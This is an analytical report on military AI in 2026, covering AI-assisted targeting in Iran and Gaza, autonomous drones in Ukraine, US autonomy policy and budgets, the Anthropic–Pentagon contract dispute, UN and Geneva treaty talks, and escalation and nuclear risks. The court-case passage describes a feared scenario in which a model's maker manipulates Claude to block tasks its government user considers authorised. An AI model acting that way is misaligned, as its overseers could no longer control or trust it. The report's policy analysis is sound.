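The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites The Guardian. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that they engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day, and gave this as an example of the growing use of AI to generate targets.

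The Pentagon's main tool was the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, Anthropic's language model Claude translated intelligence reports within Maven into plain language for officers and analysts. The United States had earlier tried out Maven in the war in Ukraine, which the American general Christopher Donahue called the project's "laboratory."

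A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams of officers worked in parallel around the clock, each team had about 29 minutes per target. Planners could also have studied missile bases, shipyards and other fixed sites for years before the war, so the first day's total may be due more to that earlier work than to new software. AI probably made a larger difference with targets that appeared or moved during the fighting, which also left the least time for review.

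Accounts differ on how much control people had over American attacks. Small Wars Journal says that AI helped American forces detect, identify and rank targets, while a human made the final decision to attack. AFP reported in Gulf News that analysts had noted autonomous weapons in American attacks on Iran. They might be describing different weapons, since a military can require human approval for airstrikes and also launch drones that search an area by themselves.

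Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* that looking only at the weapons misses the main change, which is that the lethal decision is increasingly made in the software that combines intelligence and assigns targets. They think such software should count as an autonomous weapon once it meets the usual definition. On this view, Gaza and Iran may be closer to autonomous warfare than the strike in Zaporizhzhia, even though a pilot dropped the bombs. Lavender and Maven would still fall outside their definition as long as people really do approve the attacks. Whether they do depends on how much the approval involves, and armed forces disclose very little about that.

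### More strikes without victory

Israel fought in Gaza for two years with some of the most advanced targeting software any army had used. Hamas still controlled part of the territory when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025. Israel had killed many Hamas commanders, but finding and striking people faster did not force the group to disband or produce a government to replace it.

The outcome in Iran also fell far short of complete success. The American government said it meant to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile industry and navy, and to ensure that Iran never got nuclear weapons. After 110 days, on 18 June, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum of understanding. *Nuclear arms as national power*, a hostile opinion column in Business Standard, says observers saw the memorandum as a giveaway on the nuclear question. It also notes that Trump said American strikes had "obliterated"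 the nuclear programme in June 2025, then cited the same programme as a reason for the new war eight months later.

A targeting system can find ships and missile factories, and bombs can destroy them. Achieving the nuclear aim depended partly on what Iran's leaders would decide afterwards and what they had managed to hide. Software can find a thousand targets a day without influencing that decision. The attacker is also likely to strike the most valuable targets first, so each further thousand will usually matter less.

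The strikes did not remove all danger to American pilots either. On the night of 2 April, nearly five weeks into the war, the United States lost an F-15E to fire over Iran. CSIS reports that rescuing its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. The loss and the rescue are a strong argument for sending uncrewed aircraft, and evidence that AI-assisted targeting had not given the United States complete control of the sky.

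The case that drones are succeeding in Ukraine rests on attrition. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in 2026 that since the start of winter, Ukrainian drones had killed or disabled at least 8,776 more Russian soldiers than Russia had recruited. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, he described December as the first month in which verified losses to drones exceeded recruitment. These are Ukraine's own figures, and even if they are correct, a net loss of about 9,000 is small for a Russian force of several hundred thousand. Brovdi said he had "no rose-tinted fantasies" that the war was about to end.

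AI may still have made a large difference in all three wars. Without it, Ukraine might have lost more ground, and the campaign against Iran might have taken longer or cost more American lives. We can't observe how the same armies would have fought without the software. Israel and the United States also had far stronger air forces than their opponents before they used any AI, so their successes are weak evidence of what AI adds. But the mixed results suggest that finding targets was not the main obstacle to ending these wars. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory would predict this, because even with better predictions, people still have to decide what the strikes should achieve.

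### How quickly opponents adapt

The war between Russia and Ukraine is a better test of whether AI can give one side a lasting advantage, because each side can copy the other and respond. Zaporizhzhia has improvised defences against the drones Russia sent there. According to Tom's Hardware, the city now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Workers have also put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets cost very little compared with a modern air-defence missile, but they may not work for long. Russian engineers can train the software on pictures of propane tanks surrounded by sheets, though the defenders can then rearrange them.

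Ukraine had a clearer lead in Delta, software that combines information from drones, satellites, microphones and civilian reports to show units what is around them. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers, and it grew to meet new needs during the war. Russian military theorists have repeatedly named it as a Ukrainian advantage. CSIS reports that Russia is urgently building an equivalent called Svod, and that its drone units already use a system called Glaz/Groza, which civilians helped to develop. Russia can copy Delta's functions faster than its units can adopt the habits of the Ukrainian units that use it. Ukraine has benefited from Delta for years, but the front still moves slowly.

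Neither of these advantages required the world's best AI. Dubow stresses that Russia developed its autonomous drone while struggling in the wider AI race. Nvidia's cheapest Jetson Orin modules cost $249, and the company says it cannot track them after resale. Ukrainian investigators have found the same modules in four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that Russia innovates because of its limits, and describes the Z-16E, a Russian reconnaissance drone that detects and tracks targets for the Lancet attack drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) names training, technology and partnerships as the main drivers of the Russian effort.

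The United States leads in AI research and spends far more on defence than Ukraine, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that American battlefield systems are fragmented, whereas Ukraine's Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. According to NV, the Pentagon's drone programme will have ordered just under 200,000 small drones by February 2027. Ukraine can build that many in less than two weeks at its expected rate.

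Drones have also spread to wars where neither side has an AI industry. In Sudan, strikes by drones, some of them semi-autonomous, caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones.

Autonomy in these wars has gone no further than isolated strikes in which software picks the target, with one well-documented case and several claimed ones. Terminal guidance is routine, but drones that choose their own targets are still in trials or limited use. Nobody has reported a battle fought mainly between machines. Fedorov expects the war in Ukraine to move in that direction, and Zelensky has warned, according to NPR, that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Russia went from testing self-targeting Molniyas in May to a fatal attack in July, so routine use of such drones could come soon. A whole operation in which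 humans make no attack decisions would require much more than has appeared in any of these wars.

The war in Ukraine casts doubt on the idea that AI will give one country lasting dominance. Ukraine was the first to have software that directs whole forces of autonomous weapons, at least in an early form, and Russia is copying it while the fighting continues. *Defining Autonomy*, which describes this war, predicts that the first country to build such software will gain an advantage comparable to the one from having nuclear weapons first, which it says lasted a generation. A faster and more general AI might leave a rival no time to copy it, but the war provides no evidence on that because Russia and Ukraine have been adapting to each other with cheap chips and small models.

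## What government policies, budgets and treaty votes show

Russia and Ukraine adopted autonomous weapons under the pressure of war, but how far such weapons spread also depends on governments with more time and money. Government statements are weak evidence of intentions, because officials write them to reassure voters or worry rivals. Spending is better evidence, although most money for "autonomous" systems goes to vehicles that people may still steer. Fielded weapons are the best evidence, but armies rarely reveal how their software chooses targets.

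### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. An officer might meet the standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target for a weapon that then attacks by itself.

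The Pentagon's directive slows the adoption of offensive autonomous weapons, mainly by requiring a review, but doesn't forbid it. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

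The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. In a letter about the revision, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether adversaries might use incidents involving autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases in allied countries. That risk gives even a government that dislikes treaties a reason to be cautious with these weapons.

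Just Security interprets the 2023 directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that American forces have deployed one. But the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Some projects could later produce such a weapon, including Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

### Strategy and money

In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the armed forces to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

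A revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. The doctrine is better evidence of what officers expect than a reply to a journalist, because they wrote it for their own use and did not publish it.

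The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to include a separate line for autonomy, which totaled $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for aircraft and only $1.2 billion for the software that connects the machines. The request for fiscal 2027 included more than $50 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received a few hundred million dollars the year before. Most of that money depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill, so the request is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to spend than of what it will spend.

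The Pentagon is also setting up an organisation to spend such sums, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is due to start work by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent writes that a new command needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues instead that the president can create the command himself but may need legislation to give it its own budget and buying powers. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line.

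A command is a stronger sign of lasting commitment than a speech, because it creates careers and budgets that can outlast the minister who founded it. But the commitment is mainly to uncrewed systems. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, which a force could do with a human approving every strike. The Army's plans come closer to autonomous attack, since they include "autonomous fires" (artillery, rockets and similar weapons) and autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal 2028, though it is unclear from the label who will choose the targets.

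### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute shows how much freedom the Pentagon wants in using AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and that September the Pentagon insisted that the company's Claude models be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

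Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, and said Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not decide how it fights. The Pentagon's position has a serious argument behind it, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer for wars. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails.

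On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The military itself kept using Claude in the Iran campaign, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

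The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems. She also noted, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before the designation, which would have treated the company as essential to security.

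In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law.

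Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work.

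The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using advanced AI in autonomous weapons. It doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to let Claude choose targets, since the Pentagon objected to any supplier setting limits. One company's refusal also does little to prevent such use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for rapid adoption of models from several vendors, and the June memorandum directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Drones like those in Ukraine don't need a model of Claude's size. Suppliers would have more influence over software that plans and runs a whole operation, because only a few companies may have models good enough for it.

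### China's narrow definition

Chinese strategists write of "intelligentised" warfare, the stage they expect after mechanised war and "informatised" war, which depends on computer networks. In intelligentised war, AI contributes to everything from sensing and logistics to planning, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as already evolving in this direction. The idea is much broader than autonomous weapons, so a promise to "intelligentise" the army does not commit China to removing people from attack decisions.

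China's diplomats have called for a ban on the use of unacceptable autonomous weapons, but their papers for the Geneva talks define these so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia probably met the first three conditions, at least during its flight, but it would remain legal under China's definition because its software looked for particular objects and nobody has reported that it learned by itself.

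This helps explain what Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. China abstained in the UN's October 2026 vote on autonomous weapons. A month later in Geneva, it was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3. A protocol that used China's definition would require it to give up almost nothing.

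Much less is known about what China has fielded than about what Russia has, so any estimate for China should be much less certain. China's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but observers can't tell from a parade how a vehicle's software selects targets. China's published defence budget has no separate figure for autonomous weapons. China also has not fought a major war since 1979, so foreign investigators have no wreckage to examine as they do in Ukraine.

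### Russia and Ukraine

Russia has sent drones designed to choose their own aim points into Ukrainian cities and, consistent with that, opposes binding rules on such weapons.

Ukraine supported a new protocol or was open to one, but Fedorov wants to build fully autonomous drones first and regulate them later. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while people keep the decision to strike. Most proposed treaties would allow this, but Ukraine would then have drones that could attack by themselves with only a change of policy.

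### The votes in New York and Geneva

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The resolution is not binding, and four of the five states that opposed it have nuclear weapons and large arms programmes.

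A state may vote against a rule without intending to do what the rule forbids. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Britain and France among the nine states that voted against it. All three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they seem to have objected to the resolution rather than to human control.

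The next decision came at the CCW Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating binding rules and, according to the Ukrainian report, hoped to finish within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. The conference gave experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. According to Anews, they may also recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

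Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that it stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States still would not commit to a binding treaty. The newspaper reported that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, though it described European and NATO states in general as open to a new protocol. Some of these states may accept a protocol in principle but reject the mandate on offer.

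Opponents argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, but campaigners suspected that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the weapons, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. An earlier episode, in September, supports that suspicion. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft text, and RBC-Ukraine reports that they removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. A state that merely thought the requirement unnecessary would have had less reason to work so hard to remove it, though it might also have worried that the wording would cover existing air defences.

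### Would a treaty make autonomous war less likely?

Two earlier bans suggest when a treaty can work.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban agreed | 1995 | 1997 | No ban yet |
| Military value at the time | Small | Moderate | Large and growing |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | The first two oppose binding rules |
| Signs of a violation | Soldiers with burned retinas | Mines in the ground | Often none |

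The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can prohibit a weapon before armies use it widely, as it did with its protocol on blinding lasers. But armies gave up little under that ban, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily or guide bombs.

The Mine Ban Treaty helped curb antipersonnel mines even though the great powers did not join. More than 160 states did, trade in the weapons almost stopped, and the United States largely avoided using them after 1991. But Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine some in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The norm weakened where states thought they might need mines to survive. A ban on autonomous weapons would likely face the same pressure, and these weapons are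 probably more useful militarily than mines.

A simple calculation shows what a partial treaty could achieve. Suppose that five military powers each have a 50% chance of routinely fielding autonomous weapons, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. If three of them join a treaty that cuts their chance to 20%, the figure becomes

$$1-(0.5)^2(0.8)^3\approx 87\%.$$

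The treaty barely changes the chance that at least one power fields the weapons, but it lowers the expected number of powers that do from 2.5 to 1.6. In reality, each power's decision depends on what the others do. Members might leave if a rival outside the treaty gained an advantage, while restraint by several powers might make the others less afraid of falling behind.

A treaty would therefore do more to limit the spread of autonomous weapons than to prevent a highly automated war between great powers that refused to join. It may also come late. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force after states adopted it. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in 2031.

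One country can block a decision in the CCW, so states could move faster outside it. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions went outside it in 2008, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. But the most important military powers may not take part. A non-binding text they joined might have more effect, if they wrote its limits into their own orders.

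### Why a ban is hard to verify

If 1% of a fleet's drones had software that let them attack without human approval, inspectors who checked a random sample of 300 drones would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if the software stays the same after the inspectors leave, and a state could replace it within minutes.

Inspecting a drone's hardware would reveal little about whether it needs human approval to attack, because both kinds can carry the same parts. A treaty could require every attack drone to carry a radio link, which inspectors could see, but the link would not prove that anyone approved the attacks. States would also resist showing rivals their code, because knowing which shapes the software recognises would help an enemy design decoys.

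Records of each approval might help if engineers made them hard to alter, since states could then release samples after a disputed strike. But if a drone flies without a communications link and explodes on impact, only records of approvals given before launch survive.

Investigators may find it easier to prove violations of rules about what a weapon attacks. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that are unpredictable. If investigators recovered a drone whose software had been trained to recognise soldiers, they would have good evidence of a violation without having to prove that nobody approved a particular attack. But a government that had signed a ban and meant to break it would probably encrypt the code, which Russia did not do with the drones it sent to Zaporizhzhia.

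## The case for putting military risks first

Whether a ban on autonomous weapons is worth pursuing depends partly on which danger is worst. Some people worry most that machines will widen a conflict faster than leaders can stop it. Others worry most about nuclear war, civilian deaths for which nobody is held responsible, or armed groups getting cheap autonomous weapons. An opposing camp thinks the greatest danger is losing to a rival that automates first.

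### Escalation at machine speed

Michael Horowitz's argument about escalation concerns two properties of autonomous weapons, which GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes as faster operations and less human control over choices on the battlefield. The combination is worse than either alone, because leaders can reverse a delegated decision if the fighting is slow, but in fast fighting the damage may be done before they learn of it.

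Scharre compares this danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse before any trader can respond. Regulators have limited the damage with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades the next day. In an article that CNAS (2018) republished, Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that markets should be the easier case, because trading programs work within structured rules, while military systems will face adversaries in unstructured settings.

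In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey gives an example of how two simple programs can get out of control when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that raised each seller's price whenever the other's went up. Both programs worked as intended, but within a week a book that usually cost about $50 was on sale for more than $23 million.

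The same thing could happen with force. Suppose that country A's software answers every attack with 90% of the force it received, and country B's answers with 130%. A's engineers would think they had built a system that reduces the fighting. But each exchange multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so the fighting grows tenfold in about 15 exchanges. Leaders would have about two weeks to notice and change the rules if each exchange took a day, but only about 15 minutes if each took a minute. Neither country can discover the problem by testing its own system, because the other keeps its rules secret.

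Sharkey then imagines a war in 2040 in which a sensor fault makes a Russian tank shoot down an airliner, and 22 minutes later swarms of autonomous tanks are fast approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and Tbilisi. Physical limits make this implausible. A tank moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 22 kilometres in that time, and Helsinki is well over 100 kilometres from the Russian border. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles might take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days, however good the software. Machines also run out of ammunition, and people may have to decide whether to send more.

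Jon Lindsay, co-author of *Prediction and Judgment*, has a different reason for doubting that war will be fast. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he expects automation to bring unmanageable administrative complexity and suffering in long, limited conflicts. The slow front in Ukraine fits his view better than Sharkey's. And although accidents have often raised tensions, there is no known case of an accidental war, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green acknowledge in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

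The best reply is that machines could start a war without running all of it. Ten minutes of fighting between two fleets could kill enough sailors that neither government felt able to back down. In past accidents, people have had time to work out that what happened was accidental, and it is hard to convince an enemy that a software error was an accident. Physical limits also give little protection in cyberspace, where Scharre says Russian attacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. The most plausible danger is therefore a short, violent clash that people then make worse. In RAND's 2020 wargame, the speed of machines led to unintended escalation, which is consistent with this danger but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

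As a precaution, Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an agreement on autonomous systems similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet warships notified each other of certain movements and shared information. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that a new one would work best in peacetime.

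### Nuclear warning and the temptation to delegate

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50–50. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

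No AI was involved, but the episode shows that a person can use knowledge from outside a warning system to judge whether to believe it, as Petrov did. An AI system might make the same judgement, but nobody could be confident that it would. Engineers would have to train it on simulations, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, and they could never test it under real conditions.

Better warning software could reduce false alarms and still make a mistaken launch more likely. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm in a given year and *b* the chance that the people in charge believe it. The yearly chance of acting on a false alarm is then at most

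$$f \times b.$$

Suppose an old system gives a false alarm once every ten years, and officers, who know its faults, believe 1% of its alarms. The chance that they believe a false alarm is then about 0.1% a year. A new system gives a false alarm only once a century, but officers trust it more and believe 20% of its alarms. That chance is now about 0.2% a year, so the risk has doubled even though false alarms are ten times rarer.

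Horowitz expects this problem to change with time. Early users of a technology tend to trust it too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. He considers the early period the most dangerous. But too little trust can also be harmful, because good software could detect a launch sooner, or expose a false alarm, and give leaders more time to think. Scharre suggests training an AI only to make the best case that an alarm is false. Errors by such a system could delay the response to a real attack, but they would be less dangerous than errors by a system that recommended a launch.

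Pressure to delegate could also come from conventional war. If the fighting becomes very fast, leaders may fear that an enemy will kill them or destroy their missiles before they can decide how to respond. They could plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives, or give others launch authority in advance. The Soviet Union developed a system for this purpose, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Once somebody switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, but in most of them a person had to carry out the last step.

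A government might also automate nuclear launch to frighten its enemies. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the person making it would die too, but a machine has no fear of dying. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian nuclear threat against countries that might help Estonia. All three studies gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that people found the threat more credible or were more willing to give in to it if a machine would carry it out. Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not.

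A survey is very different from a real crisis, in which a leader would have to prove that the machine was switched on and that nobody could switch it off. Horowitz also gives strong reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want reliable weapons and full control over them, and leaders dislike giving up choices about escalation. He thinks the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to take risks with AI. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would therefore be more tempted than the United States, and dictators who distrust their officers might be too.

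States' promises follow the same pattern. Horowitz lists China, the United States, Britain and France among the states that have said they will not hand key nuclear decisions to AI, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan are not on the list. The promises therefore cover the states that probably need them least, and Scharre offers no ready way to verify them. They also do not stop AI from shaping the information leaders use to make decisions. Even so, a state may keep a promise that serves its own interest without inspections.

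Even with people in charge of the launch, there would also be a danger from "entanglement", which Acton (2018) describes as nuclear and conventional forces sharing bases or command systems. Some Chinese missile bases, for example, control both kinds of missile. In a conventional war, an autonomous weapon ordered to destroy a communications centre might also cut off part of China's nuclear force, and Beijing could take this for the start of a nuclear attack. Acton found that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such targets, so human planners could also hit a shared target by mistake. Automation would add to the risk if it left less time to notice which targets were shared.

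### Civilian deaths and who answers for them

Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross start from harm that is already occurring. The Red Cross warns that armed forces will struggle to predict and limit the effects of autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In a 2016 report with a Harvard Law School clinic, Human Rights Watch argued that telling a fighter from a civilian often requires judging intentions from tone of voice or movement, which machines would probably never do reliably.

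Identifying what a person is carrying does not settle whether an attack would be lawful. In an example from Scharre's interview, software may learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than a soldier can. But a man with a rifle may be a farmer guarding his house against bandits, while a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the right comparison is with real soldiers, who may be tired, angry or frightened. A drone can wait to see whether a stranger is armed, because losing it costs only money, while a soldier who waits may die. This argument is strong when the target is a tank in an open field and much weaker in a crowded town. Human Rights Watch counters that armies rarely limit weapons to the easy cases. Supporters of cluster munitions used to describe attacks on isolated desert targets, but armed forces used them in populated areas of Iraq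 in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

AI has improved greatly since 2016, so "never" is a risky forecast. Current models can discuss whether a farmer might need a rifle, but that is not evidence that they would judge correctly from a blurred image in a few seconds. Scharre would be very cautious about using them this way. We would learn more from a trial in which soldiers and machines judged the same ambiguous scenes than from either side's argument from principle.

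Accountability is a separate problem, since even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people. Human Rights Watch considers who could be held responsible. A machine cannot form a criminal intention. The commander did not order the specific attack, and the law holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The programmer usually meant no harm. Victims could sue, but American law largely protects the government and its weapons contractors from such suits. A fund could compensate families without proof of fault, but it would not establish who was to blame.

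Critics answer that someone always decides to use the weapon and can be responsible without controlling each attack. Legislators could make this responsibility clearer by punishing officers who release autonomous weapons when they should have foreseen unlawful deaths, though some errors would still be impossible to foresee. Part of the accountability gap already exists, since people seldom stand trial for mistaken airstrikes today. Autonomy widens it by removing the pilot, who is often the easiest person to question.

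*The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article in Help Net Security, argues that the gravest danger is governments deliberately using these weapons against civilians. Greater accuracy does not protect against this, because a weapon that could reliably recognise ambulances could be instructed to hunt them as well as to avoid them. In Zaporizhzhia, people programmed the drone to fly towards a civilian area, and its software then reportedly chose the object to attack.

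### Cheap weapons in more hands

The UN human rights office warned before the Geneva conference that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people, unless states prohibit such weapons. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also expects that military AI could speed up the spread of weapons and strengthen armed groups. Russia's drones use cheap commercial chips, which suggests that this would be hard to prevent.

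Autonomy would mainly help a small group by letting it launch more drones at once. Ten people with remote controls can steer ten drones. If the drones found their own targets, the same ten people could prepare 200 over several weeks and launch them together from far away, with no radio signal for police to trace. Smaller states would gain in the same way, and they could also buy finished weapons. Sharkey reported in 2020 that the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, had accused China of already exporting autonomous weapons to the Middle East.

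The main objection to treating autonomy as a new terrorist threat is that armed groups can already hit refineries and other fixed targets without it. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi Arabia's air defences and halved the country's oil output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, though Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran. The drones probably flew to coordinates entered beforehand. Autonomy would help armed groups most against moving targets, such as people and vehicles.

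A treaty would not bind the groups that people fear most. It could still help by reducing the number of finished weapons that armies stockpile, sell and lose to thieves, since a group that steals a tested swarm does not have to build one. But it would do little about homemade weapons, and governments would have to rely on police work, control of explosives and better air defences at airports and stadiums to counter them.

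### The danger of falling behind

The strongest argument against restraint is that all these dangers are easier to survive than defeat. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. A country that insisted on human approval could lose its air defences in the first hour, before it could change its policy. On this view, restraint is also risky, because citizens of a defeated country may spend decades under occupation.

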